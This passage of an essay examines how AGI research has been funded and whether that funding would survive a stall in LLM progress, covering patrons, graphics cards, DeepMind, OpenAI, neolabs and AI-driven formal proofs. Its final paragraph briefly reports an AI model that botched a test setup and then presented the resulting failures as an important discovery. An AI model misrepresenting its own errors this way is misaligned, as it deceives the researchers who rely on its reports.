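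Neural networks even earned some commercial income. At Bell Labs, Yann LeCun built networks that read handwritten digits, and by the late 1990s machines based on his work were reading more than a tenth of the cheques written in the United States. But few companies concluded from this that neural networks were the way to build everything else.

Could a private investor have taken the patrons' place? In 2012 Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won a major image recognition contest by a wide margin. They formed a company with no products, and Google bought it for $44 million. Imagine an investor in 1987 who somehow knew this would happen and would own the whole company. At a discount rate of 10%, she could have paid at most

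44 / 1.1²⁵ = 4.1

million dollars. That might have covered a small group for some years. But she would not really have owned the discovery, because Hinton had published backpropagation and anyone could use it. Google was paying for three people who had shown they were good at it. And in 1987 nobody knew.

This history can make the patrons look more far-sighted than they were. The Canadian institute's first AI programme also supported researchers who worked on logic, an approach that is not behind today's LLMs. The institute supported different approaches without trying to pick a winner, as Bush would have advised. Nobody has a list of the other unfashionable ideas that small charities supported over the same 25 years and that came to nothing.

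### What gamers paid for

Krizhevsky trained the winning network in less than a week on two Nvidia graphics cards, which cost about $500 each and were made for computer games. Drawing a game's images means doing the same simple arithmetic for millions of pixels at once, and training a neural network requires very similar arithmetic.

No AI laboratory could have commissioned such a chip. Suppose that a chip costs $300 million to design. If three million gamers buy one, each contributes $100 to the design. If 300 laboratories are the only customers, each has to contribute $1 million before manufacturing begins. The makers of LISP machines faced this problem in the 1980s. They sold specialised computers to a small number of AI programmers and lost to firms that sold general-purpose computers to engineers generally. Neural network researchers benefited from a mass market because they could use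 chips whose design gamers had paid for.

Nvidia did not plan its role in early AI research. In 2009 Geoffrey Hinton told a large audience of researchers to buy Nvidia's graphics cards, then asked the company for a free one. Nvidia refused, and it didn't make AI a priority until several years later.

Gamers paid for the graphics cards that scientists later used, which is the best evidence in AI's history for the view that short rewarded steps can close a gap by accident. But it isn't a pure case, because scientists could use the cards easily only with CUDA, software that Nvidia released in 2007 to let programmers use a graphics chip for other calculations. Nvidia's chief executive persisted in spending heavily on CUDA for years before it found many customers, which displeased shareholders. Ian Buck, the engineer who led the work, had earlier adapted game cards for scientific use as a student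 at Stanford, with support from the US government agency DARPA.

### DeepMind and OpenAI

By 2010 companies were using AI, but very few people would admit to trying to build AGI. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London that year to build it. Hassabis and Legg had met at a neuroscience unit at University College London, which Hinton had set up in 1998 with money from a charity of the Sainsbury supermarket family.

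DeepMind's early investors included Peter Thiel, Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, three technology entrepreneurs who took the prospect of AGI seriously when most investors didn't. The company had no significant revenue. In late 2013 it showed that one program could learn to play several Atari games from only the screen image and the score. Google bought the company in January 2014 for a reported £400 million.

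DeepMind's founders expected their work to take decades, but its investors had waited only three or four years. They needed only a demonstration and a richer buyer, like a drug investor who sells after the first successful trial. Google bought the company and funded the longer wait. DeepMind lost £470 million in 2018 and £477 million in 2019, and its parent company wrote off a debt of £1.1 billion. Google could absorb this with the profits from its search engine, somewhat as AT&T could rely on its telephone monopoly. It also got useful technology in return, such as better speech synthesis. Leyton-Brown and colleagues point out that the Atari work led within a few years to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won its developers a Nobel Prize.

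OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit, partly because its founders worried about Google controlling AGI. Musk, Thiel, Sam Altman and others pledged $1 billion, but OpenAI received about $130 million in donations. This was generous for a laboratory of that size, but by 2017 its leaders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year for computing, which no donor was offering.

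In March 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take investment. It limited the first investors' returns to 100 times what they put in, and it warned them to think of the money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. Microsoft could benefit without waiting for AGI, because OpenAI agreed to buy its computing from Microsoft and some of the investment would come straight back as sales. OpenAI began to sell access to its language models in 2020.

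At both companies, people who cared about AGI for its own sake paid for the early years, before there were results. They could afford to because the work then cost millions of dollars. When costs rose to billions, these patrons could no longer cover them, but by then each company had enough results to show another company that had other reasons to pay.

### Whether it took believers

In December 2023, a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Thane Ruthenis tentatively argued in *All of Thane Ruthenis's Comments + Replies* that business alone might take a few decades longer to build AGI. Ruthenis was responding to the worry that closing OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic would achieve nothing because others would replace them. Ruthenis thought that believers in AGI had founded all three when the subject was close to taboo, and that few other organisations had a serious plan to build it.

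Another commenter objected that inventions hardly ever depend on one inventor, just as the telephone didn't depend on Bell, and that AI had advanced about as fast as the supply of chips allowed. Ruthenis replied that the right comparison was the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. Such a project needs talent, a leader with a definite aim and billions of dollars, all in one place, and a rival with only one or two of these won't get far. This is a fair answer to the telephone example but a weaker one to the point about chips.

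To see why, suppose that a believer will spend B dollars to train a model now, and that a cautious firm will do the same once the price has fallen to b. If the price halves every h years, the cautious firm is late by

h × log₂(B / b)

years. If B is $100 million, b is $5 million and the price halves every two years, the delay is a little under nine years. For the delay to reach 30 years, the cautious firm would have to refuse to spend more than about $3,000. So unwillingness to pay can explain a delay of years, but hardly one of decades. Ruthenis's estimate requires something else, which is that businesses wouldn't have thought of the project, or would have thought of it and not taken it seriously.

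There is some evidence for that. Google had the money, the chips and the researchers who invented the transformer in 2017, yet OpenAI made ever larger transformers the centre of its plans. On the other hand, Google's researchers invented the transformer while trying to improve a product, machine translation, and Google had started its own neural network group in 2011, before it owned DeepMind. Without the believers, the main ingredients would probably still have existed by about 2020. Somebody would then have had to try combining them on a large scale, and it seems unlikely that dozens of rich companies would all have failed to do so until the 2040s.

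The beliefs seem to have been sincere. *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind warned that AI could cause human extinction, while most executives at the large technology companies played this down. If the warnings were only a way to sell AI, the large companies should have made them too. Tallinn, who had also backed DeepMind and had worried about the dangers of AI for years, led Anthropic's first major funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021.

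Since ChatGPT, investors have needed much less belief in AGI to fund it. *AI 141 Give Us the Money*, a newsletter from late 2025, reports that OpenAI had lost over $10 billion in one quarter and planned to lose over $100 billion more, while Anthropic planned to lose only $6 billion before it made a profit. People who have never thought about AGI can lend or invest on that scale if they expect enough customers. Ruthenis argued that closing three companies would set the work back by decades. That argument would therefore have been much stronger in 2015, and it has become weaker since Ruthenis made it.

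Ruthenis had already argued that language models are not AGI, so money for larger ones isn't money for AGI. If that is right, the boom is weak evidence about whether anyone would fund AGI itself. The argument gets harder to defend as language models become able to do more. Conviction may also still matter inside the companies. In *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport thinks the idea of superintelligence is a fantasy. But his conversations with people connected to the laboratories have persuaded him that futurist ideas, more than pressure to please investors, drive much of the laboratories' riskier behaviour.

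### The prediction that governments would have to pay

At a conference in Prague in 2018, not long before OpenAI turned to investors, a group of investors explained why nobody like them would fund AGI. Futurism's *If We Ever Want Artificial General Intelligence, Governments Need To Invest* reports that they wanted their money back, with a profit, within five to ten years, and AGI was much too far away for that. They concluded that governments would have to pay first, and that private money could follow once there were a few solutions worth backing. Some of them suggested that governments should let private managers like themselves invest the money.

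Microsoft's $1 billion arrived less than a year later. The panel was right about how long ordinary investors will wait, but it overlooked rich companies, which can wait longer, and the possibility that a laboratory might find something to sell along the way. One panellist, Marian Gazdik, rightly said that investors are like sheep and wait for someone else to make the first big move.

Governments were paying too, though mostly not for AGI. In the 2000s DARPA offered prizes for driverless vehicles and funded the research that produced Apple's assistant Siri. Brachman, Gunning and Burke (2020), in *Integrated Artificial Intelligence Systems*, describe both as part of the agency's persistent support for combining many abilities in one system, which they consider the key to general intelligence. DARPA (2018) announced more than $2 billion for the next generation of AI. Canada adopted a national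 AI strategy only in 2017, five years after Hinton's students had won their contest with a neural network.

The panel's theory is more accurate about the past. Governments did pay first. According to the National Research Council, federal money supported the vast majority of university computing research in the United States, and nearly everyone who founded or staffed the AI companies had trained at a university. In 2018 the investors wrongly thought the government-funded stage was far from over.

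### One history

Patrons, believers and customers who wanted something else each paid for parts of the work, without any shared plan. Nobody can know whether any one of them was necessary, because history can't be rerun without them. Without the Canadian institute, researchers might still have found neural networks through cheque readers. Without computer games, they might have used slower chips and reached the same point ten years later, or given up.

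AGI research was also lucky that the stages that needed the most faith were the cheapest. They cost a few thousand dollars for a summer or a few million for a start-up, and costs reached billions only when there was something to sell. If neural networks had needed a billion dollars' worth of computing before they did anything impressive, the charities and entrepreneurs who kept the research going could not have paid for it, and it is difficult to think of a company that would have paid in 1987 or even 2010.

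## Whether AGI research would continue if current methods stopped improving

For now, AI models are improving so quickly that funding AGI research doesn't require patience. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates the longest task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Its paper *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's mostly software tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours. An earlier forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, found a similar rate, roughly tenfold a year, but predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, which METR's November figures don't show yet.

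Better models also bring in money. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd puts the combined earnings of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion a year by July 2026. If LLMs can become AGI, companies can get there by pursuing short-term profit, but if LLMs stop improving first, somebody will have to pay for a search for new methods, which may take years.

### How soon another idea might come

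Scott Alexander thinks such a stall would be short. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published in May 2026, he estimates the wait for the next big idea with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted T years will typically last about T more. His figures match the formula

P(wait longer than t years) = T / (T + t)

where T is the time since the last idea of that size. The formula assumes that today is equally likely to fall anywhere in the interval between one breakthrough and the next. The fraction of the interval that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The wait is longer than t only if that fraction is below T / (T + t), so this is also the probability.

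| Size of the idea needed | T | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As big as the transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| As big as modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |

Alexander emphasises the 25% column. Even someone who is sure that AGI needs an idea as big as the transformer should put the chance of finding that idea within three years at one in four, and three years is about when believers in LLMs expect AGI. But the same assumption gives a one in four chance that the idea will take more than 27 years. This is a good reason not to dismiss AGI as distant, though it only weakly supports expecting a new idea soon.

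Alexander's list includes one very long gap, the 43 years between the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network from 1967, and modern deep learning in 2010. In 1976, the formula would have given a median date of 1985 for the next breakthrough, with a 21% chance that it would come in 2010 or later. The long gap is therefore consistent with the formula, but it shows that the median is a poor guide to when the next breakthrough will come.

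The estimate of a 40% chance within six years also covers only one idea as big as the transformer. If AGI needs two, and the search for the second can't begin until someone finds the first, the chance of having both within six years is about 11%, assuming each wait follows the same formula. Tsvi expects several ideas that have to come one after another, so he could accept Alexander's method and still expect a long delay.

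Alexander thinks the wait will probably be shorter than the formula implies, because AI has far more researchers than it used to. But the wait depends on how many of them are looking for something other than a better LLM. If a field grows from 10,000 people to 100,000 while the share working on alternatives falls from 50% to 5%, the number working on alternatives stays at 5,000.

### Who writes the proposals

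Alexander also claims that the leading laboratories would get past a stall within months by trying proposals already "lying around". This is hard to reconcile with his view that they avoid new paradigms while scaling works. Either others must be developing most of these proposals while scaling continues to work, or the laboratories must be doing more of this work than he suggests.

The chance of finding a method that works depends heavily on how many proposals have been developed. If each has an independent 5% chance of working, a laboratory that can try 20 has a 64% chance of finding at least one that works, while a laboratory that can try only five has a 23% chance. A company with enough chips can test 20 proposals at once, but it can't make up for ten years in which nobody was paid to develop 15 of them.

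AI has been through a similar stall before. When the market for expert systems faltered in the late 1980s, neural networks already existed, but companies didn't turn to them in earnest until about 2012. Alexander reasonably answers that neural networks then lacked computing power, and today's laboratories have plenty. He points out that scaling up took most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT, and that a new method could use the chips companies already own.

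But a new method may also need new data. World models, which learn to predict how an environment will change, are one of the main alternatives to LLMs. In *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in Transformer, the head of the world-model start-up Odyssey compares current general-purpose world models to GPT-2, a language model from 2019. To improve as much as language models have since then, they would need far more data, ideally first-person video of ordinary tasks. No existing collection of such video is comparable to the text on the internet, so start-ups pay people to wear cameras on their heads while they cook and do laundry. Collecting enough video could take much longer than a few months.

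### The complaint that LLMs crowd out other research

Richard Sutton, the reinforcement learning pioneer, thinks the field has chosen the wrong method. Developers freeze an LLM's weights (the strengths of its connections) after training, so it can take notes about a user but its network no longer learns. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he says the world is too complicated for anyone to teach a machine everything in advance, so a mind has to keep learning from its own experience.

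Simply unfreezing the weights doesn't work well, because each new example can damage what the model has already learned, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed propose that the network learn a separate speed of change for each weight, so that most weights barely move with each new example. They would also keep adding new units with random weights, because ordinary training gradually reduces the variety that the network started with.

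Javed doubts that anyone could add these methods to an existing LLM, since a network has to learn how to learn from the beginning. Alexander expects progress to resume where LLMs left off, but that would be difficult if Javed is right. A company that adopted Sutton's approach could reuse its chips and data, but it would have to train a model from scratch and might have nothing competitive to sell for some time.

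Sutton has also seen a company move away from his kind of research. DeepMind opened its first laboratory outside Britain with him in Edmonton, Alberta, in 2017, and Google decided to close it in January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT. In *Edmonton AI guru Rich Sutton has lost his DeepMind* (Kennedy-Glans, 2023), Sutton said that the closure would shift DeepMind from reinforcement learning towards language models, and that people would come to see this as a mistake. He planned a nonprofit institute that would publish everything and take money only from donors and companies that wanted the research done.

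He eventually joined Keen Technologies, an AI company founded by the game programmer John Carmack. In 2026 he and Javed left to start Oak Lab, according to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*. Its funders aren't publicly known, but Sutton mentioned to his hosts from Sequoia Capital, a large venture capital firm, that he had talked to the firm that day about investing. He hopes to have a much better method of continual learning within a couple of years. The longer-term aim is a mind with a trillion parameters, or adjustable weights, that runs on 20 watts, about what a human brain uses. Javed thinks this could be possible in five to ten years if hardware keeps improving.

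The AI researcher François Chollet made a related complaint in June 2024, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. He said that leading laboratories had stopped publishing their best work and that LLMs had drawn attention and money away from everything else. Chollet had designed a reasoning test, ARC, on which language models did badly at the time. But according to the ARC Prize, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the latest version in November 2026 with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models, and 70.3% with the standard one. The test therefore no longer gives much support to the idea that the money went to the wrong method.

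Sutton and Chollet are probably right that LLMs took a larger share of the field's money and people after 2022. It is less certain that LLMs reduced the total amount of other work. Chollet co-founded a company in 2025 to pursue his own approach, and since then investors have put several billion dollars into laboratories run by people who doubt that scaling is enough.

### The bear case and what has happened since

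In March 2025, Thane Ruthenis, who thought that the early AGI companies depended on believers, published a detailed forecast that AI progress would stall, *A Bear Case* (Ruthenis, 2025). He expected LLMs to keep improving, but in ways that mattered less and less. Training them on tasks with checkable answers would make them reliable at those tasks, but they would fail at others. He also expected the companies to keep raising money however doubtful the bet looked, because they would have nothing else to do.

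Events have overtaken several of his predictions.

| Prediction in March 2025 | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 would bring subtle improvements and meaningless jumps on benchmarks | Models went from tasks of about an hour to tasks of up to 27 hours |
| Longer chains of reasoning probably wouldn't solve mathematics | A mathematician at Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI, Claude |
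| Reports of AI producing new ideas would prove misleading or selective | The Lean community certified that proof as correct |
| Reinforcement learning wouldn't help much where answers are hard to check | Still disputed |
| LLMs would be useful tools in the 2030s, but not AGI | Too early to tell |

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, was among the most famous open problems in mathematics. The mathematician Alpöge guided the approach, so the AI did not work entirely alone. But Ruthenis had written that if AI solved mathematics, he wouldn't know how to estimate the consequences, and that it might invalidate the rest of his predictions. Mathematics still has open problems, but he now has to rely on that fact much more than he expected.

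His claim about checkable answers is better supported. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the speed-up was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, and notes that other abilities may not have sped up as much. But METR reports that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score. If progress stalled only on such tasks, companies would still have a great deal to sell.

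Ruthenis and Alexander disagree less about dates than their titles suggest. Ruthenis guessed that a large laboratory or a start-up would find the missing ideas in 5 to 15 years, which means between 2030 and 2040. Alexander's median for an idea as big as the transformer is 2035. Neither expects the search to stop for lack of money.

### Investors who pay for alternatives

Neolabs, start-ups that raise money for research before they have a product, now do much of the work that Alexander expects the large companies to avoid. Four of the largest recent neolabs have each raised about $1 billion or more in a single round.

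| Neolab | What it is trying | Raised in 2026 | Plans for a product |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | World models that predict events in abstract terms instead of pixel by pixel | $1.03 billion | No plans for revenue when it raised the money |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Reinforcement learning without human examples | Over $1 billion | None yet, and probably none for a long time |
| World Labs | World models that generate scenes | $1 billion | Already has an interactive video generator |
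| Discovery Loop | AI that runs experiments and learns from them | $1.2 billion | Its own machine-learning research first, then science and engineering |

Yann LeCun started AMI Labs after leaving Meta, where he had been chief AI scientist. David Silver, a former student of Sutton's who led DeepMind's reinforcement learning research, founded Ineffable. According to Transformer, he believes that an AI could become superintelligent by learning from experience and play, without imitating people. His program AlphaZero learned chess without studying any human games and beat the strongest conventional chess program.

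Jeff Dean and three colleagues founded Discovery Loop after leaving Google in August 2026. The company wants AI agents to run thousands of experiments at once, an approach that may lead to a new paradigm but doesn't require one. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research* that Geoffrey Hinton, LeCun and Google's parent company invested.

Smaller sums are available too. Fortune (2026) reports that Sara Hooker's Adaption Labs raised $50 million in seed funding to build models that learn continuously, which is close to what Sutton wants. Unreasonable Labs, which combines language models with explicit logical rules, raised $13.5 million. In *Better Wings*, the venture firm GV explains why it funded the start-up Flapping Airplanes and argues that the next advance will come from a different approach rather than more chips.

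These investments are the best evidence that some people will pay for alternatives while scaling still works. AMI Labs raised about eight times as much in one round as OpenAI received in donations as a nonprofit, at a time when LLMs were improving quickly.

The total is harder to establish. Leonis Capital, a Silicon Valley venture firm, estimates that investors have put $94.3 billion into 119 neolabs since 2024, in a report that the technology publication Founder Park (2026) translated into Chinese. Radical Ventures' *The Rise of the NeoLab* gives a much lower figure of $40 billion for more than 40 companies over three years. Both firms have an interest in the subject. Leonis is a small AI investor with a second fund of $25 million, and Radical co-led Discovery Loop's round.

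The two totals differ largely because there is no agreed definition of a neolab. Leonis includes makers of humanoid robots, military drones and drug discovery systems. It also includes Mistral, a French company that sells LLMs and has about $400 million a year in revenue. Much of the $94.3 billion is therefore not funding work on a new paradigm. Leonis sorts the companies by how much it costs to test their main idea and how quickly they could sell the result.

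| Cost of testing the idea | Time to first sales | Companies | Share of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Slow | 60 | 60% |
| High | Quick | 24 | 30% |
| Low | Quick | 26 | 8% |
| Low | Slow | 9 | 2% |

Most of the money goes to companies that will be slow to sell anything, the opposite of what a simple theory of impatient investors predicts. The last row seems closer to that prediction. Research that is cheap and slow gets about $1.9 billion, and Leonis notes that universities and charities have traditionally paid for this kind of work. It may include some of the best proposals to have ready, since a small experiment can often show that an idea is promising before anyone pays to scale it up.

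### What happens when the first billion runs out

A company that raises $1 billion and spends $250 million a year will run out of money in four years, however long its founders say they plan to work. If it rents more chips and spends $500 million a year, the money will last two years. It will then have to persuade investors again, who will want to know what it has found.

Some investors also commit money in stages. They announce a large sum, pay part of it at once and release the rest when the company meets agreed conditions. Like the option to stop after a failed drug trial, this limits their losses and can make them willing to back a riskier idea. But the researchers can't treat the full sum as protected funding. If a laboratory gets its money in four parts and has an 80% chance of receiving each of the last three, provided it received the one before, its chance of getting everything is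 0.8³, or about 51%. A condition such as beating an LLM on a popular test might also push the laboratory back towards the methods it was founded to avoid.

Neolabs have no equivalent of the clinical trials that drug companies can show investors. Only 16 of the 119 in the Leonis report had disclosed any revenue. Neolabs' technical milestones are mostly private and differ between laboratories, so investors look at the founders' careers, recent hires, access to chips and how keen other investors are. Leonis points out that the last of these is circular, since enthusiasm in one funding round becomes a reason for a higher price in the next.

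A circular price can fall without any bad news about the research. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion before it had a product. In late 2025 it reportedly tried to raise more at a valuation of $50 billion but didn't complete the round. A lower price also makes it harder to keep staff, because neolabs pay researchers partly in shares. The article *AI Is Going Back to the Lab* says that some prominent researchers have already returned to large technology companies, whose offers can exceed $100 million, and that this has rattled investors.

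High valuations limit patience in another way. Leonis considers a superintelligence laboratory worth $32 billion that needs another $15 billion before it sells anything. If it is eventually worth $100 billion, someone who invests today makes only about 2.5 times their money, because later investors take part of the company. By the earlier formula for the longest acceptable wait, an investor with a discount rate of 10% could wait

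ln(2.5) / ln(1.1) = 9.6 years

if success were certain. If the chance of success were one half and failure paid nothing, the limit would be about 2.3 years. Investors who wait longer must either expect AGI to be worth far more than $100 billion or want something besides a financial return. Leonis thinks that governments and very rich individuals suit such projects better than venture funds do.

### Research and products inside the large companies

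The largest AI companies are looking for alternatives to current methods, so Alexander overstates their caution. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks there is a roughly 50% chance that AGI still needs one or two big ideas. His company has been building world models since at least 2025. OpenAI recently hired Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, to study new designs. *Transformer* describes similar work on world models at Meta and Microsoft.

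OpenAI and Anthropic can easily afford to research alternatives to current methods. One percent of their combined revenue of $100 billion would be $1 billion a year, about as much as AMI Labs raised in total. Access to chips is scarcer than money, and any chip used to test a strange idea could instead be training or running a product.

Suppose a manager has enough chips for one large training run. A better LLM would almost certainly bring in another $2 billion, while a new method has a 5% chance of being worth $30 billion, or $1.5 billion on average, so she should train the LLM. She might still give a few researchers 1% of the chips to test the new method on a small scale, since the results could change the odds. If LLMs stalled and the next one would bring in only $1 billion, she should switch to the new method, even though it is no better than before.

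This supports Alexander's prediction that a stall would make companies turn to new ideas. It also explains why people with such ideas leave while LLMs are doing well. According to the Leonis report, researchers start companies when their employer gives them less computing power than they think their idea deserves. LeCun, Silver and Dean all left large companies within about a year. Some probably also wanted shares in a new company, and investors were offering good terms, so these departures don't prove that their employers refused to support the work.

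Who employs these people may not matter much to AGI research as a whole. Google's parent company invested in Discovery Loop, so it may still profit from Dean's work. If a neolab finds something that works, a large company can copy it or buy the lab, as Google bought DeepMind. AGI research would lose more if researchers stayed at large companies, worked on products and never developed their ideas far enough to interest an investor.

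### A stall in progress and a stall in money

If LLMs stopped getting much better, customers might still go on paying for today's models for decades, as they went on buying expert systems through the 1990s. Companies could compete by making the models cheaper and fitting them into more products. The large companies would then have plenty of money for new ideas, but less urgency than Alexander assumes. If improvements shrank a little each year, there might be no particular moment when anyone decided that LLMs had failed.

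In the other kind of stall, revenue falls short of expectations and investors leave. Companies would have a strong reason to look for new methods but much less money to fund the search. Neolabs would be in trouble too, even those that had predicted the stall, because they depend on many of the same backers. Nvidia, which sells most of its chips to companies that train and run today's AI, has shares in 34 of the 119 neolabs that Leonis counted. If total AI investment fell from 100 to 20, the share going to alternatives would have to rise from 5% to 25% to keep their funding unchanged.

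Some of those investors would probably see the stall as proof that the alternatives deserved more money. But most people who lose money on one kind of AI don't immediately put what is left into another. The investors who funded the neolabs in 2026 did so during a boom, and they haven't yet had to wait through a bad year. Safety fears or a new law could also stop AGI research, even if funders were willing to wait.

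Even a severe loss of funding would probably not end AGI research, because new learning methods can cost as little to develop as neural networks did when funding was scarce. Sutton moved to the University of Alberta in 2003, during an AI winter and while he was seriously ill with cancer. He told Sequoia Capital that he had wondered why he kept doing research when he expected to live only a few months, and decided that it was probably habit. People like him could keep developing ideas through another AI winter, but training a very large model on one of those ideas would still have to wait for a funder with billions of dollars.

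## Whether AI makes slow research cheap enough to need no protection

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, has a five-year public grant of £1 million to rewrite much of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, so that a computer can check it. In August 2026 Anthropic's AI, Claude, rewrote the whole proof in Lean in 11 days. If AI can shorten many projects this much, work that once needed long-term funding will fit within an ordinary three-year grant.

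### Years of work in days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes how dozens of copies of Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean, with only occasional instructions from one researcher. In early attempts, the copies lost track of the project and stopped working together. They succeeded once they had a shared map of which theorems to prove next.

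The run produced about six billion tokens, the pieces of text that a model writes. A comparable model costs $50 per million, so The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* works out a price of

6,000 × $50 = $300,000

This calculation is only an illustration, because it leaves out the cost of the text that the agents read, and Anthropic pays less than its customers do to run its models.

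Two other projects translated known proofs into Lean in 2026. The company Axiom Math translated the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), roughly 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills about 15,000 pages. Han (2026) reports in *AI写下近百万行代码* that a team led from Tsinghua University in Beijing had already used AI to translate four theorems that the classification relies on.

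| Proof translated into Lean | Time with AI | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 11 days | A five-year grant to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s |
| Four theorems used in the classification | Under 7 months | 15 people took six years over one of the four |
| The whole classification | 24 days | No human team had finished it |

A member of the Tsinghua team said in Han's article, published on 3 September, that a full translation of the classification was still a very long way off. Axiom announced a full translation less than eight weeks later.

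These projects mostly checked existing mathematics. Axiom's agents found 34 notable problems in the published record and proved one new result along the way. In a blog post, Xena's *FLT* (2026), Buzzard writes that mathematicians learn "essentially nothing" about the theorem from the Fermat translation, because he was already 99.9% sure of the proof.

The work that required patience had happened decades earlier. Andrew Wiles spent about seven years on Fermat's Last Theorem, mostly in secret, while Princeton paid him a professor's salary. He announced a proof in 1993, but a reviewer's question exposed a gap that took him another year to repair. Claude's 11 days of work replaced years that Buzzard's team had expected to spend, but did not replace Wiles's work on the original proof.

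The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 is much better evidence, because the proof was new. A young mathematician who worked only on the hypothesis would have risked her whole career. Alpöge guided Claude's approach, so someone still had to pick the problem and have some idea of how to attack it, but he did not have to persuade a funder to support him for twenty years.

OpenAI announced in August that its Astra model had solved ten open problems. *Math used to be strangely hard for LLMs* mentions a cost of $2,000, but adds that a fair price would include failed attempts and part of the cost of developing the model. If each attempt cost $2,000 and one in fifty succeeded, each solution would cost $100,000, a third of the median American university grant that Myers and Tham found. Even counting failures, trying many hard problems could be cheaper than paying one person to work on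 a single problem for three years.

### What a shorter wait is worth

A funder with a discount rate of 15% a year values a payoff one year away more highly than the same payoff ten years away, by a factor of

1.15⁹ = 3.5

In the earlier example, a project costs 100 and is worth 1,000 to society, of which a firm can keep 200. If the firm receives that 200 in ten years, it is worth 49 today, so the firm refuses the project. If AI brings the payoff forward to next year, the 200 is worth 174 today and the firm accepts, even though it is no more patient than before.

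Faster research does much less to attract funding when the funder can't own the discovery. If the firm keeps only 20 of the 1,000, a payoff next year is worth 17 today, so the firm still won't spend 100. It would fund the project if AI also cut the cost to 10. For a theorem, lower cost may therefore matter more than speed, since a university or a hobbyist can afford a cheap project that earns nothing.

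AI also shortens the time between signs of progress. Lean can check each step of a proof as soon as someone writes it, so the mathematician with half a proof could show a funder that her half is correct, though not that the other half exists. The map that guided Claude through Fermat's Last Theorem came from a finished proof, and nobody has such a map for an unsolved problem.

### When quick projects get quicker too

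The biologist who never starts her six-year idea has a list of shorter projects, and AI speeds those up as well. Suppose that it makes everything ten times as fast. A ten-year project now takes a year, and a one-year project takes about five weeks. An investor who discounts at 15% used to value the quick payoff 3.5 times as highly as the slow one. The ratio is now

1.15⁰·⁹ = 1.13

so the delay has almost stopped mattering to the investor.

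AI may not make long projects count for more with a hiring committee that counts papers, because a scientist can still write ten short papers in the time one long project takes. A long project does become somewhat safer if AI shortens it to a year, because it will end before her grant does. But if her rivals now publish ten papers a year, the committee may come to expect the same of her.

The best evidence on how AI has affected scientists' choices so far is "Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus", which Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu, Yong Li and James Evans published in *Nature* in 2026. They used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers relied on AI. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations and began leading research projects 1.37 years earlier.

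Hao and colleagues also found that AI research covered a 4.63% narrower range of subjects than other research, and that the scientists who followed up on it engaged with one another's work 22% less. AI seems to draw people towards subjects that already have plenty of data, and questions that nobody has studied usually have very little.

The contraction is small, and ambitious scientists may have been the first to adopt AI, which would make its effect on their careers look larger than it is. Most of the papers also predate agents that can run a project by themselves. Still, the career rewards went to people who used AI on well-supplied subjects, so AI may strengthen the incentive to do short-term work while also shortening slow projects.

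Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, show how easy it has become to take the next small step in research. They gave an AI system the data and code behind 4,452 economics articles. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles or their appendices. For 923 it also produced a new extension that fitted the article's existing goals and assumptions. This work is useful, and much of it would have taken economists a long time, but by design it is limited to questions they had already asked.

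### Who thinks of the question

AI has done best on problems that people had already stated exactly and whose answers a computer can check. The Riemann hypothesis is a problem of this kind. In much slow research, people spend years working out what to ask, and until then they have neither an exact problem nor an answer for a computer to check.

The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work, such as planning a study or designing a chart. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the best models proposed promising directions for research but had trouble turning them into usable experiments. In a pilot experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models.

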